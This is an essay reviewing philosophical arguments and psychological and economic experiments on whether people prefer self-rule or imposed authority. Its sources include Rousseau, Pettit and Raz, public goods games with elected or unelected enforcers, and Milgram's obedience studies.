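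Friesen's *Seeking Structure in Social Organization* proposes that the same need for structure makes hierarchy attractive, which is closer to wanting a ruler. But a hierarchy can have an elected head, and an employee who likes clear instructions can still resign. None of these studies let people choose between a leader they could remove and one they couldn't. They give some reason to think that frightened or powerless people want safety and predictability, and will back someone who promises both. The claim that such a person must be impossible to remove still depends on Hobbes's argument that a ruler with limits cannot keep the peace.

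## The view that people want self-rule, or rule they accept as legitimate

Suppose engineers write a safety code for a country's building sites without consulting builders or the public. The code prevents many deaths, and inspectors apply it equally to every firm. Some philosophers would say a builder still has a complaint, because people should have a hand in making the rules they live under. Others would say she has little to complain about if the code helps her do what she already had reason to do. A competent and fair ruler whom nobody can vote out might satisfy the second group for years, but could never satisfy the first. Writers tend to group the two positions together because, under both, order is acceptable only on certain terms.

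### Obeying only oneself

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), looked for a state in which each person would obey only himself and stay as free as before. He thought that acting on every appetite is a form of slavery, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". Citizens can be free under law in this sense if they make the law together and each votes for what he thinks is in the common interest, which Rousseau called the general will.

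A citizen who loses a vote must still obey a law she opposed. Rousseau answers that the result shows she was mistaken about the general will, and that making her obey only forces her to be free. A builder who voted against the safety code and still thinks it foolish is unlikely to be convinced. Rousseau's standard is also very demanding. He thought the English were free only while they were electing a parliament, and slaves again once it was elected.

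Immanuel Kant argued that a person is morally bound only by laws that her own reason gives her, and that she finds them by asking whether she could will that everyone act as she proposes to act. He was more cautious about political self-government. He thought a law was just if a whole people could have agreed to it, a test a king can apply alone, and he denied that subjects may ever rebel, even against a tyrant. Someone can therefore accept Kant's account of moral autonomy and still live under laws she had no part in making.

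John Stuart Mill cared more about how making choices affects people. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he accepts that the young should learn from others' experience, but thinks a mature person should interpret it in his own way. In his view, judgment and moral preference are like muscles, and people exercise them only by making choices. A young man who takes the career his father picked may do well in it, but he has had no practice in deciding what to do with his life. Mill therefore has a reason to object to someone else making all of a person's decisions, even if the decisions are good.

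These arguments are about what is valuable and don't establish what people want. Mill acknowledged in the same chapter that the main obstacle to individuality was that people in general were indifferent to it.

### The slave of a kind master

Pettit does appeal to what people think. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says the Romans thought a free person could choose within a standard range of matters, protected by law, whatever anyone else wanted. In an interview with Persuasion, he says the Romans illustrated this with a slave who has a kind master. She may come and go as she likes, but only while he stays in that mood, and his heir may be less kind. In a Prospect interview, *Just freedom*, he calls it a "very solid intuition" that nobody can be free under another person's thumb, even if that person is really nice.

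Many liberals define freedom as the absence of interference, and they have a reasonable reply. If likely interference counts as well as actual interference, the slave is already less free than her neighbours, because her master could start interfering tomorrow. Pettit answers that this view would let the slave gain freedom through flattery. She could charm her master so thoroughly that he would almost certainly never interfere, but she would have to spend her life pleasing him.

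That answer seems right about the slave, but it doesn't settle what people object to in her position. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny challenged Pettit's use of non-domination and traced many such complaints to an objection to being another person's inferior. One explanation can apply without the other. For example, a remote panel of engineers might have unchecked power over a builder who doesn't feel inferior to it.

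Pettit demands less control for citizens than Rousseau does. Engineers could keep drafting the safety code, as long as the builders and everyone else could control them through elections and by contesting particular decisions.

### Is autonomy a psychological need?

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan claim that people everywhere need autonomy, along with competence and close ties to others. According to their self-determination theory, people do worse without these whether or not they say they want them. Autonomy here means acting willingly and endorsing what one does, as opposed to feeling pressured. A person can therefore have plenty of autonomy while willingly following someone else's instructions.

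Deci and three colleagues tested part of this in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994). They gave people the tedious job of watching a computer screen and pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared. The experimenters varied three kinds of support: explaining the point of the task, acknowledging that it was boring, and avoiding controlling language such as "should" and "must". They then left each participant alone with the task and other things to do. People who had received more support spent more of this free time on the task. Those who carried on after receiving little support tended to report that they had not enjoyed it or felt free, as if they were pressuring themselves to continue.

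The experiment is good evidence that the way an instruction is given affects how willingly people follow it. It is weaker evidence that people want self-rule, because participants worked willingly when the instructions were tactful and well explained, even though they had no say in what the task was or how to do it.

Critics doubted that autonomy matters equally everywhere, since much of the early research studied Americans. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave anagrams to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose which set to solve. The experimenter chose for a second group and told a third that their mothers had chosen. White American children solved the most anagrams and kept playing longest when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen.

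Self-determination theorists reply that a child who trusts her mother can endorse her mother's choice, and so act autonomously in their sense. This saves the theory, but it makes autonomy compatible with a great deal of direction by other people. Both groups did worst when the experimenter, a stranger, made the choice, and this result deserves as much attention as the difference between the groups. Most rulers are more like the stranger than the mother, although many present themselves as parents.

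Broader surveys support Deci and Ryan. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures*, surveyed just over a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, students who felt more autonomous also reported greater well-being, even if they expressed little desire for autonomy. Students may feel freer because they are happy, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that the need for autonomy is peculiar to the West. The questionnaires did not cover whether people in these countries want to govern themselves politically.

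Reactance is a narrower and more rebellious reaction. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people believe they are free to do something, a threat to that freedom makes them want it back and makes the forbidden option more attractive. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues had students rate several records and promised they could pick one to keep. When the students learned that the record they had ranked third would not be available, they rated it higher than before.

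An actual law had a similar effect. When the Miami area banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues compared women there with women in Tampa, where the products remained on sale. The Miami women rated phosphate detergents as more effective than the Tampa women did. The two cities may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why women in Miami would already have favored phosphates.

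Reactance may not last once people think a restriction is final. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a law lowering speed limits was certain to pass, and others that it was likely to pass but might still fail. Compared with people who read nothing about the law's chances, those who thought it might fail disliked it more. Those who thought it certain liked it more, and may have been forming an adaptive preference. If reactance does fade in this way, it would be more useful against a ruler who is still consolidating power than against one who looks permanent.

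Neither line of research shows how much people would give up to keep the right to make a decision themselves. Economists have since measured this by letting people pay to keep that right.

### Authority as a service

Raz's test of legitimacy is part of the most developed account of why a free person might accept someone else's directives. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. He answers that authorities exist to serve the people they direct, a view he calls the service conception.

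A builder putting up a scaffold, for example, already has reasons to care about its strength, since she doesn't want to kill anyone or waste steel. The engineers who wrote the building-site code considered the same reasons, and they also had test results and accident records that she lacks. If she would misjudge ten scaffolds in every five hundred on her own, and the code would be wrong about one, she does better by her own standards if she follows it.

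She gets this benefit only if she stops deciding each case for herself. If she follows the code only when she agrees with it, she will do exactly what she would have done without it, and make all ten mistakes. Raz therefore says that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it rests on, instead of being weighed alongside them. She needn't follow the code when it is obviously wrong. If a misprinted rule requires a scaffold to carry four hundred times its load, she can spot the error without redoing the engineers' work.

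Under this theory, an authority can bind some people and not others. A structural engineer who knows more than the committee may not be bound by the code where an apprentice is. Placani says in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that the theory also requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, and thinks this requirement causes trouble for it. The builder turned to the engineers because she knows less than they do, so she can't check their reasoning directly and has to rely on evidence such as their qualifications and the number of collapses. If a government conceals the collapses, she can't use that evidence either.

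Raz's second condition limits how far good results can justify authority. It requires that, on the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself. Decisions about scaffolds easily meet this condition, but decisions about marriage do not, at least for most people in societies where they choose their own partners. An agency with an outstanding record of happy matches could advise them, but it would have no authority to marry them off.

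Political decisions are harder to classify. Stronger scaffolds raise rents, so even the safety code requires someone to decide how much extra rent is worth paying to prevent a death. Engineers know how scaffolds fail, but they have no special knowledge about that trade-off. If citizens have a claim to settle such trade-offs themselves, the second condition rules out leaving those decisions to experts, and Raz's position moves much closer to Pettit's.

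Critics think Raz should have said more about this. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his test of better results doesn't capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a related objection by Scott Hershovitz, that the test gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator, and finds it stronger than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. A defender can point to the second condition, but it helps only if governing ourselves matters more than governing well, and the service conception doesn't settle whether it does.

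### Wolff's anarchist objection

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argues in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970) that no amount of expertise could solve the problem. He defines obeying as doing what someone says because that person says it. By this definition, passengers on a sinking ship aren't obeying the captain if they follow his orders only because confusion would drown people. They would also follow a fellow passenger's shouted instructions if the others were doing so.

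Wolff then argues, drawing on Kant, that anyone who can reason about her choices has a duty to take responsibility for them. She may listen to advice, but she must decide for herself what she ought to do. A state claims that she should obey its laws because they are its laws. If she accepts that claim, she neglects her duty, so Wolff concludes that no state has legitimate authority over anyone who takes autonomy seriously. The anarchist still follows her own country's laws, as a sensible tourist follows the laws of Britain, out of prudence and because order is useful.

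Wolff concedes that a patient can reasonably give up some autonomy by putting himself in a doctor's hands. If so, the duty to decide for oneself must sometimes yield to other considerations, and it is no longer obvious that it can never yield to a state.

Raz replies that the builder uses her judgment well when she sees that she makes fewer mistakes by following the code. She took responsibility when she decided whose directives to follow, and she can reconsider if the engineers turn out to be incompetent. Gur (2024) points out in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Raz accepts the importance Wolff gives to autonomy and argues that authority is compatible with it. But Gur thinks some tension remains even if Raz is right, because one part of the builder's autonomy gives way to another. Because she decided to follow the code, she doesn't decide how strong this scaffold should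 be.

That seems the fairest verdict, and the two philosophers also differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Raz doubts that there is a general duty to obey the law. Both would ordinarily tell the builder to follow a good safety code, and both would let her disregard a law that doesn't help her act well.

Wolff is no more optimistic than Mill about what people want. He says most people accept their rulers' claims without thinking, out of habit or at the sight of a uniform.

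### Fair treatment and compliance

In the spring of 1984, the social psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone to find out why people obey the law, and a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. They reported how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts. According to Tyler's own summary in *Obeying the Law in America*, both the legitimacy of the authorities and people's own views of right and wrong influenced whether they obeyed the law. The fear of getting caught mattered much less than many policymakers assumed.

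*Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of the resulting book, describes the chain Tyler proposed. People who get a chance to speak are more likely to think a procedure is fair, those who think procedures are fair are more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and those who see them as legitimate are more likely to comply. Tyler uses "legitimate" in Weber's sense, to describe what people believe about an authority.

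If the chain holds, a government can keep people's cooperation through bad times by treating them fairly. Hamilton suspects that this has limits. She notes that revolutionaries usually talk about who gets what, and rarely about procedure. A chance to complain may not pacify people who are short of food.

The larger difficulty is establishing causation. Someone who rarely breaks the law has fewer unpleasant meetings with the police, and may think well of them for that reason. A trusting temperament could also produce both the good opinion and the lawful behaviour. Interviewing the same people twice helps, but only 291 people in the second round had recently had a meaningful encounter with the police or courts. Hamilton also warns that several causal models might fit such data equally well. In addition, Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their lawbreaking.

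Later experiments had mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned sixty roadside breath-testing operations either to normal practice or to a script in which officers explained the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. Drivers who got the script thought better of the police, although only about one in eight returned the questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) ran a similar trial in Scotland, drivers at the scripted stops reported less trust in the officers and less satisfaction with them.

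*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022), comes closer to measuring compliance. The trial randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime spots in three American cities to officers who had taken an intensive course in fair treatment. Crime incidents were 14 per cent lower there than in the other spots, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people, but they did not regard the police as significantly more legitimate. In Tyler's account, fair treatment makes people more obedient by making the police seem more legitimate. Fair policing may therefore reduce crime for a different reason, at least when well-trained officers do it.

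Even if Tyler is right about the reason, the "voice" in his chain can carry much less influence than a self-governing citizen would want. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students could comment before he decided, some only after he had announced his decision, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still rated it as fairer than those who could not speak.

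## Experiments in which people choose who makes and enforces the rules

For two decades, economists have run experiments in which people choose between groups with and without an enforcer and are paid according to how their group does. Participants usually choose anonymously at a computer, and a careless choice costs them money, so these experiments avoid many of the problems with using surveys and everyday obedience as evidence of what people prefer.

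### The public goods game

Most of the experiments use a version of the public goods game. In a typical one, four players each hold 20 tokens, which they can exchange for cash at the end. Each player decides privately how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it.

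If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider keeps his 20 tokens and collects 0.4 times the other players' 60, which gives him 44 and leaves each of them with 24. Whatever the others do, a player gains 0.6 tokens for each one he withholds, so four selfish players would contribute nothing and end up with 20 each. Real players tend to contribute about half their tokens at first and less as they see others free ride.

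If a central authority fines players more than 0.6 tokens for each token they withhold, contributing earns a player more than free riding. Since full contribution leaves each player 12 tokens better off than no contribution, the authority is worth having if it costs each player less than 12 tokens.

In many experiments, players can also punish each other by spending one token to take three away from someone else. The lone free rider gained 12 tokens by withholding, so the other three need to spend only slightly more than four tokens between them to leave him worse off than if he had contributed. But each would rather someone else paid. Economists call this second-order free riding, and it gives Hobbes's followers a reason to expect that people will need a common enforcer. In practice, many players pay to punish free riders anyway.

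### Moving to a group that punishes

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 German students choose between two groups at the start of each of thirty rounds. Members of both groups could contribute to a shared pool, but only in one group could they pay to punish or reward each other. Only about a third joined the group with sanctions at first. Contributions in the group without sanctions then collapsed, and by the end more than nine in ten players had moved to the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed the full amount.

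The players could see what people in both groups were earning, so they may have moved for the money rather than because they liked discipline. That fits Hobbes's claim that people accept restraint because of what it gets them. It doesn't support his conclusion that they need a sovereign, because the group they moved to had no ruler and every member could punish every other member.

### An elected judge and an unelected authority

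Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, added a central enforcer to the options. They divided 128 people in Zurich, mostly students, into eleven populations of about twelve. In each of twenty rounds, players chose among four kinds of group. The first had no punishment, and the second let members punish each other. The third also let members punish each other, but they first stated how much everyone should contribute and saw the average answer. In the fourth, members also stated how much everyone should contribute, and they elected a judge by majority vote every round. Only the judge could punish, and the members shared the cost.

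Almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment, and the group without punishment soon emptied. About 55 per cent of players settled under the judge, and about 45 per cent in the peer group with a stated norm. But few of the eleven populations split that evenly. In four, every player ended up under the judge, and in six, at least two thirds chose the peer group with the norm. Perhaps many players went where the others were going.

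The researchers then ran a version in which nobody could state a norm. The judge's share rose to about 70 per cent, and the peer group's fell to about 30. People therefore seem to want a judge partly to settle what each person owes, and they rely on one less when they can settle it another way.

Under both arrangements, contributions soon came close to the maximum. Peers punished 96 per cent of those who gave less than the group's average, compared with 65 per cent under the judge, and took more from them. But they also punished about 8 per cent of those who gave the average or more, while judges punished fewer than 3 per cent. Of the judges chosen in the first election, 87 per cent had been their group's top contributor in an earlier part of the experiment, when nobody could punish.

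People were less keen on an enforcer they had not elected. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) recruited 330 people in Bonn and divided them into thirty populations. In each, one person chosen at random was the authority for the whole game, and the other ten were "citizens". Every four rounds, the citizens chose to live under the authority, in a group with peer punishment, or in a group without punishment. The authority earned the average of what its citizens made before punishment and paid nothing towards the penalties, so it had a reason to make them contribute but no reason to punish sparingly.

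When everyone could see exactly what others had contributed, the group with peer punishment was the most popular choice. Its members contributed 18.4 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 14.4 under the authority. When the researchers made reports of each person's contribution accurate only 90% of the time, the three groups were about equally popular, with the authority slightly ahead overall. When the reports were accurate only half the time, people most often chose the group without punishment.

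Citizens' choice of enforcer depended largely on who got punished. They tended to leave an enforcer, whether a peer group or an authority, that punished people who had contributed a lot. When reports of contributions were slightly unreliable, peers punished full contributors more heavily than authorities did, partly because peers punished more severely in general. Under those conditions, authorities who punished apparent contributors less often than peers did were clearly the most popular choice, though only four of the ten populations had such an authority. When information was perfect, even these authorities did not attract a majority.

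In *Who to Punish?* (2009), Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman had group members vote on whether to allow punishment of low, average and high contributors. The votes showed the same concern for protecting people who kept the rules, as no group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Groups were wary of punishment at first, but most eventually allowed it against low contributors, and they then achieved high contributions without wasting much on penalties.

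### Voting for a rule that binds everyone

A player who moves to a stricter group accepts its rules only for herself, while a vote sets the rules for everyone. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) tested whether this difference affects how much enforcement people choose, in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*. They put 125 biology students in Kiel into groups of five and offered them two kinds of authority, both financed by a tax. One fined people who did not contribute to the common project, and the other, stricter one also fined people who did not pay the tax.

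The students first tried both authorities. They earned an average of €0.86 per round under the stricter one and €0.63 under the laxer one, where many avoided the tax. Then, in ten groups, each student chose an authority for herself every round. The other fifteen groups each voted once and had to keep the winning authority for fifteen rounds.

In eight of the ten groups whose members chose individually, most students began under the laxer authority. Twelve of the fifteen groups that voted picked the stricter one. Among the individual choosers, the share under the stricter authority gradually rose from about 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five. But the delay cost them money, and they earned €0.64 per round compared with €0.86 for the voters. The researchers call the advantage of voting a "democracy premium".

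Afterwards, students who had chosen individually said they had hoped that everyone would play fair without the extra fine. In *Democracy pays*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, Hilbe says that people will often impose rules on themselves if they know the rules apply to everyone. That resembles the mutual promise in *Leviathan*. However, the vote also fixed the rule for fifteen rounds, while the individual choosers could switch at any time. The voters may have chosen more carefully because they had to live with the result. Having individuals make one binding choice for all fifteen rounds would help separate the two explanations.

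The voters also had little to fear from the authority, because it was a computer program that imposed fixed penalties and couldn't take bribes or persecute anyone. They voted for compulsory taxes and accepted fines for evading them, which is very different from choosing a ruler.

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, players could either punish free riders themselves or pay into a fund that would punish them. Players chose the fund more often, especially when those who refused to pay into it were also punished. But this added penalty reduced the group's overall earnings, so people don't always choose the cheapest way to keep order.

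In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2014), Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran let groups vote on whether to have automatic fines with a fixed running cost. According to Nicklisch and colleagues, voters responded more to that cost than to whether the fines were high enough to make contributing profitable. In the four-player example, such voters would care more about whether the authority costs 2 tokens or 8 than about whether it fines people 0.4 or 0.8 for each token they withhold. But a fine of 0.4 is too small to stop a selfish free rider, so even a cheap authority might be a waste of money.

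Voters can also turn down enforcement that would help them. In an experiment by Maria Bigoni and co-authors, most participants voted against a penalty, even though it helped groups on which the experimenters imposed it. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster suggest one reason in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (2018). They offered players a tax that would lower everyone's payoffs if nobody changed their behaviour, but would make cooperation the best choice and so leave everyone better off. Most players voted against it, noticing what it would cost them but underestimating how much it would change other people's behaviour. When the researchers corrected those beliefs, support for the tax rose.

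This partly supports the case for imposed order, because a well-informed ruler could sometimes give people a better result than they would choose. But it also weakens the claim that people want such a ruler. These voters refused an enforcer when they had the chance, and better information changed some of their minds.

### Whether it matters who chose the rule

DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, compared chosen rules with identical imposed ones. Forty groups of four Indiana University students played a computer game in which they moved around a field collecting tokens worth two cents each. New tokens grew near existing ones, so a group that collected too fast soon had nothing left to collect. After three rounds without a rule, half the groups voted for one, such as waiting sixty seconds before collecting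 or dividing the field into four private plots. The researchers gave each of the other groups a rule that one of the voting groups had picked, so the rules themselves could not explain any difference between the voting and non-voting groups.

In half of the groups in each set, any player could also enforce the rule by spending two cents to take four cents from someone else. Groups that had voted on their rule and could enforce it collected the most tokens and followed the rule best. Groups that could enforce an imposed rule did worst, and their harvests were not clearly better than when they had no rule. Groups that could not enforce their rule came in between, whether they had voted on it or not.

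The researchers then took away the power to fine. Groups that had voted on their rule and enforced it kept cooperating, but groups with an imposed and enforced rule used up their tokens about 125 seconds into a four-minute round, compared with about 210 seconds in the other conditions. Players had used fines about equally often in groups that voted (30 times) and groups that didn't (36 times), so heavier punishment doesn't explain the collapse.

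Immediately after the vote, students who had voted accepted their rule no more than students who had been given one. After three rounds of play, the voters were more accepting, but only in groups that could also enforce the rule. In groups that voted but could not fine anyone, members who disliked the winning rule ignored it and took what they could. The players apparently wanted both a say and some assurance that those who lost the vote would comply. This matches self-determination theory's claim that people work more willingly at what they endorse, but it also suggests that a government without penalties would disappoint many of the people it consulted.

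There were only ten groups in each condition, and the players did the fining, so no group had a ruler who both made and enforced the rules. Other studies support the general finding about voting. Groups that vote for a rule may cooperate more simply because they contain more cooperative people. To account for this, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had a computer randomly decide whether a group's vote would count in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Among people who had voted the same way and ended up under the same rule, those whose rule was decided by vote still cooperated more than those whose rule was decided by the computer.

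Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri found a similar effect with human enforcers. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (2012), more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers played a public goods game, some under a monitor who could punish. Farmers contributed more when they had a monitor, and the increase was larger when they had elected the monitor instead of having one picked by lottery.

Letting people vote on a rule does not always make them cooperate more. According to DeCaro and colleagues, one public goods experiment found that a contribution target worked no better when people voted on it than when the experimenter set it, because the losing voters refused to cooperate. The benefit of a vote may also fade when new people arrive. In *Inherited Institutions*, a first generation of players cooperated more under a rule they had voted for than under one imposed by a random draw. A second generation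 inherited the rule and learned how it was chosen, but not how well the first generation had cooperated. Knowing that earlier players had voted for the rule did not make them cooperate more. If this holds outside the laboratory, a ruler who won one fair election could not rely on it for long, because it would not make people who were too young to vote in it more willing to cooperate.

### What people pay to keep a decision

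None of these studies measures how much people value deciding for its own sake, because the player who picks a judge or a rule also expects to earn more from it. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated these two motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They paired a principal with an agent, and one of them had to choose between a project that was better for the principal and one that was better for the agent, then decide how much effort to put into the chosen project. The principal could keep the decision or hand it to the agent, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over must have been about equally attractive to her.

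The researchers later presented the two options as lotteries, with the same chances and payments but no decision attached, and asked each principal how much money each lottery was worth to her. A principal who cared only about money would value them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17 per cent more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to stay in charge.

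David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found a similar preference with a simpler method in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right, so overconfidence could not account for the result. If they had only wanted to win, participants would have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. On average, they gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

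A principal who keeps a decision also keeps power over someone else, so her choice might reflect a desire to rule as much as a dislike of being ruled. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives in *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014). They found that people valued decision rights mainly to keep others from interfering in their outcomes, and less to affect another person's outcomes. Pettit expects people to object to a master for roughly the same reason.

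These premiums are modest. In the four-player example, an enforcer who got everyone to contribute would raise earnings by 60 per cent, from 20 tokens to 32. Someone who would give up 15 per cent to keep control should readily accept that enforcer. But people may care more about deciding whom to marry or what to say in public than about a quiz question, and nobody knows whether the premium for one small decision indicates how much they would give up to keep control over their whole way of life.

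### Effort lost under control

Being controlled can also affect how hard people work. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave each agent 120 points and let him pass any number to a principal, who received double. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require him to pass a minimum amount or leave him free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents passed about 23 on average if left free and about 17 if controlled. The minimum stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they otherwise would have. Most of these principals seem to have anticipated this, because they chose not to impose the minimum.

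The agents seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the limit, because they passed more when the experimenters set the same minimum than when the principal chose it. This is hard to reconcile with the foraging game, where a rule from the experimenter did badly once players could enforce it. Perhaps people don't mind a fixed limit from outside the group but do resent a fellow player who fines them for breaking a rule they never chose.

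The result is also less robust than its fame suggests. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). Some agents again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to make control unprofitable for the principal. A controlling ruler might therefore lose some goodwill and still benefit, especially if he needs only minimal compliance. He would lose more if he needed people to do more than he could check.

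### Small stakes, students and an open door

The participants in Bonn earned about €16 for two hours. Larger payments might not change behavior much, since Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser found in *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* (2008) that raising the stakes had no significant effect on contributions or punishment. But a student who turns down a judge in the laboratory risks only a few euros. Hobbes's argument is about people who are afraid for their lives, and even a large payment can't reproduce the fear of a mob or a secret police force.

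Most of the players were also students in wealthy countries with fairly reliable courts and police. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game in sixteen cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players punished high contributors nearly as much as free riders. Nicklisch and colleagues chose Bonn knowing that such punishment was rare there, and they suggest that a central authority might be more popular where such punishment is common. Trust may matter too. DeCaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Björn Vollan (2008) in which penalties reduced cooperation among Namibian groups with high trust but increased it among South African groups with low trust, especially when those groups had voted unanimously for the penalties.

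The most important difference from political life is how easily people could leave. In Bonn and Zurich, moving to another group was free, which Nicklisch and colleagues call "an extreme assumption". They made this assumption so that people's choices would reflect only what they thought of each arrangement, but free movement also protected citizens from bad authorities. Authorities who often punished apparent contributors had a high turnover of citizens, and for most of the game more than half of their citizens were newcomers. If citizens had been unable to leave, the same authorities would have ruled all ten of them until the end.

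In *Autocratic Leadership in Social Dilemmas* (2004), Mark Van Vugt and colleagues studied how people use the option to leave a group whose leader decides alone. According to DeCaro and colleagues, people left such groups even when they earned less by leaving. This is the most direct laboratory evidence against a preference for imposed order, though the participants knew they could leave.

The experiments give good evidence that people come to want enforced rules once they have seen what happens without them, and that many are happy to let someone else do the enforcing. The evidence that people want to govern themselves is weaker. They cooperate more under rules they have voted for and will pay something to keep making decisions themselves, but they also join an unelected authority if it makes fewer mistakes than their neighbours. No study described here offered people an enforcer whom they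 could neither vote out nor leave and who could use the position for private gain.

A more informative experiment could offer each group two equally competent judges, both able to keep part of the fines they collect. Members could vote one judge out at any time but would have to keep the other for the whole game, and nobody could leave the group. Each participant would privately state how much extra money she would need to accept the permanent judge, and the researchers would sometimes act on her answer to give her a reason to be honest. A participant who wanted imposed order for its own sake would pay to have the permanent judge, while one who cared only about results would accept him for a little more than she expected him to steal.

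A few people might prefer the permanent judge for Hobbes's reason, fearing that free riders would vote out anyone who punished them. The researchers could check this by giving some groups a judge whom only a large majority could remove, so that a few free riders couldn't vote him out for being strict. Halfway through, they should ask all participants again, with a real chance that the new answers would take effect. That would show whether people who had willingly accepted a permanent judge still wanted him after living under him.

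## What obedience and support for strong leaders show

Most players in the public goods games accepted an enforcer, but they could leave if he treated them badly. Writers who think people want to be ruled usually cite evidence about harsher forms of authority. In the early 1960s, ordinary Americans gave a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. In some countries, more than half of people tell pollsters they would welcome a leader whom neither parliament nor the courts could stop. But trust, fear and dislike of a rival party could also explain the obedience and the poll answers.

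### Milgram's shock machine

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited volunteers for what he called a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher" and an actor the "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in another room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next in a row of thirty switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner protested and eventually fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, 65 per cent of participants in the baseline version went to 450 volts.

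Milgram concluded that people who enter a hierarchy stop feeling responsible for what they do and see themselves as instruments of whoever is in charge. But he ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, and FORRT gives obedience rates from 0 to 92.5 per cent, with an average of about 43. Nearly everyone carried on when they had only a minor task and someone else pressed the switches. About a fifth carried on when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, and nobody did when two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue. Any appetite people have for obedience therefore depends heavily on the circumstances.

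Two versions of Milgram's experiment give better evidence of what participants wanted. When they could choose the level of shock themselves, only one in forty chose the maximum, so hardly any were keen to hurt the learner. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following instructions. They could have left and kept their payment, which Milgram had told them was theirs just for coming. They apparently wanted to avoid a confrontation, which looks more like acquiescence than a wish for direction.

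Reicher, Haslam and Smith argue in *Working Toward the Experimenter* that participants identified with the experimenter and helped him because they believed in his scientific work. They and their colleagues later called this explanation engaged followership. Participants also heard the learner's appeals, and anything that brought the learner closer or made the experimenter less credible could change whose side they took. This explains the wide spread of results better than a general habit of deference does.

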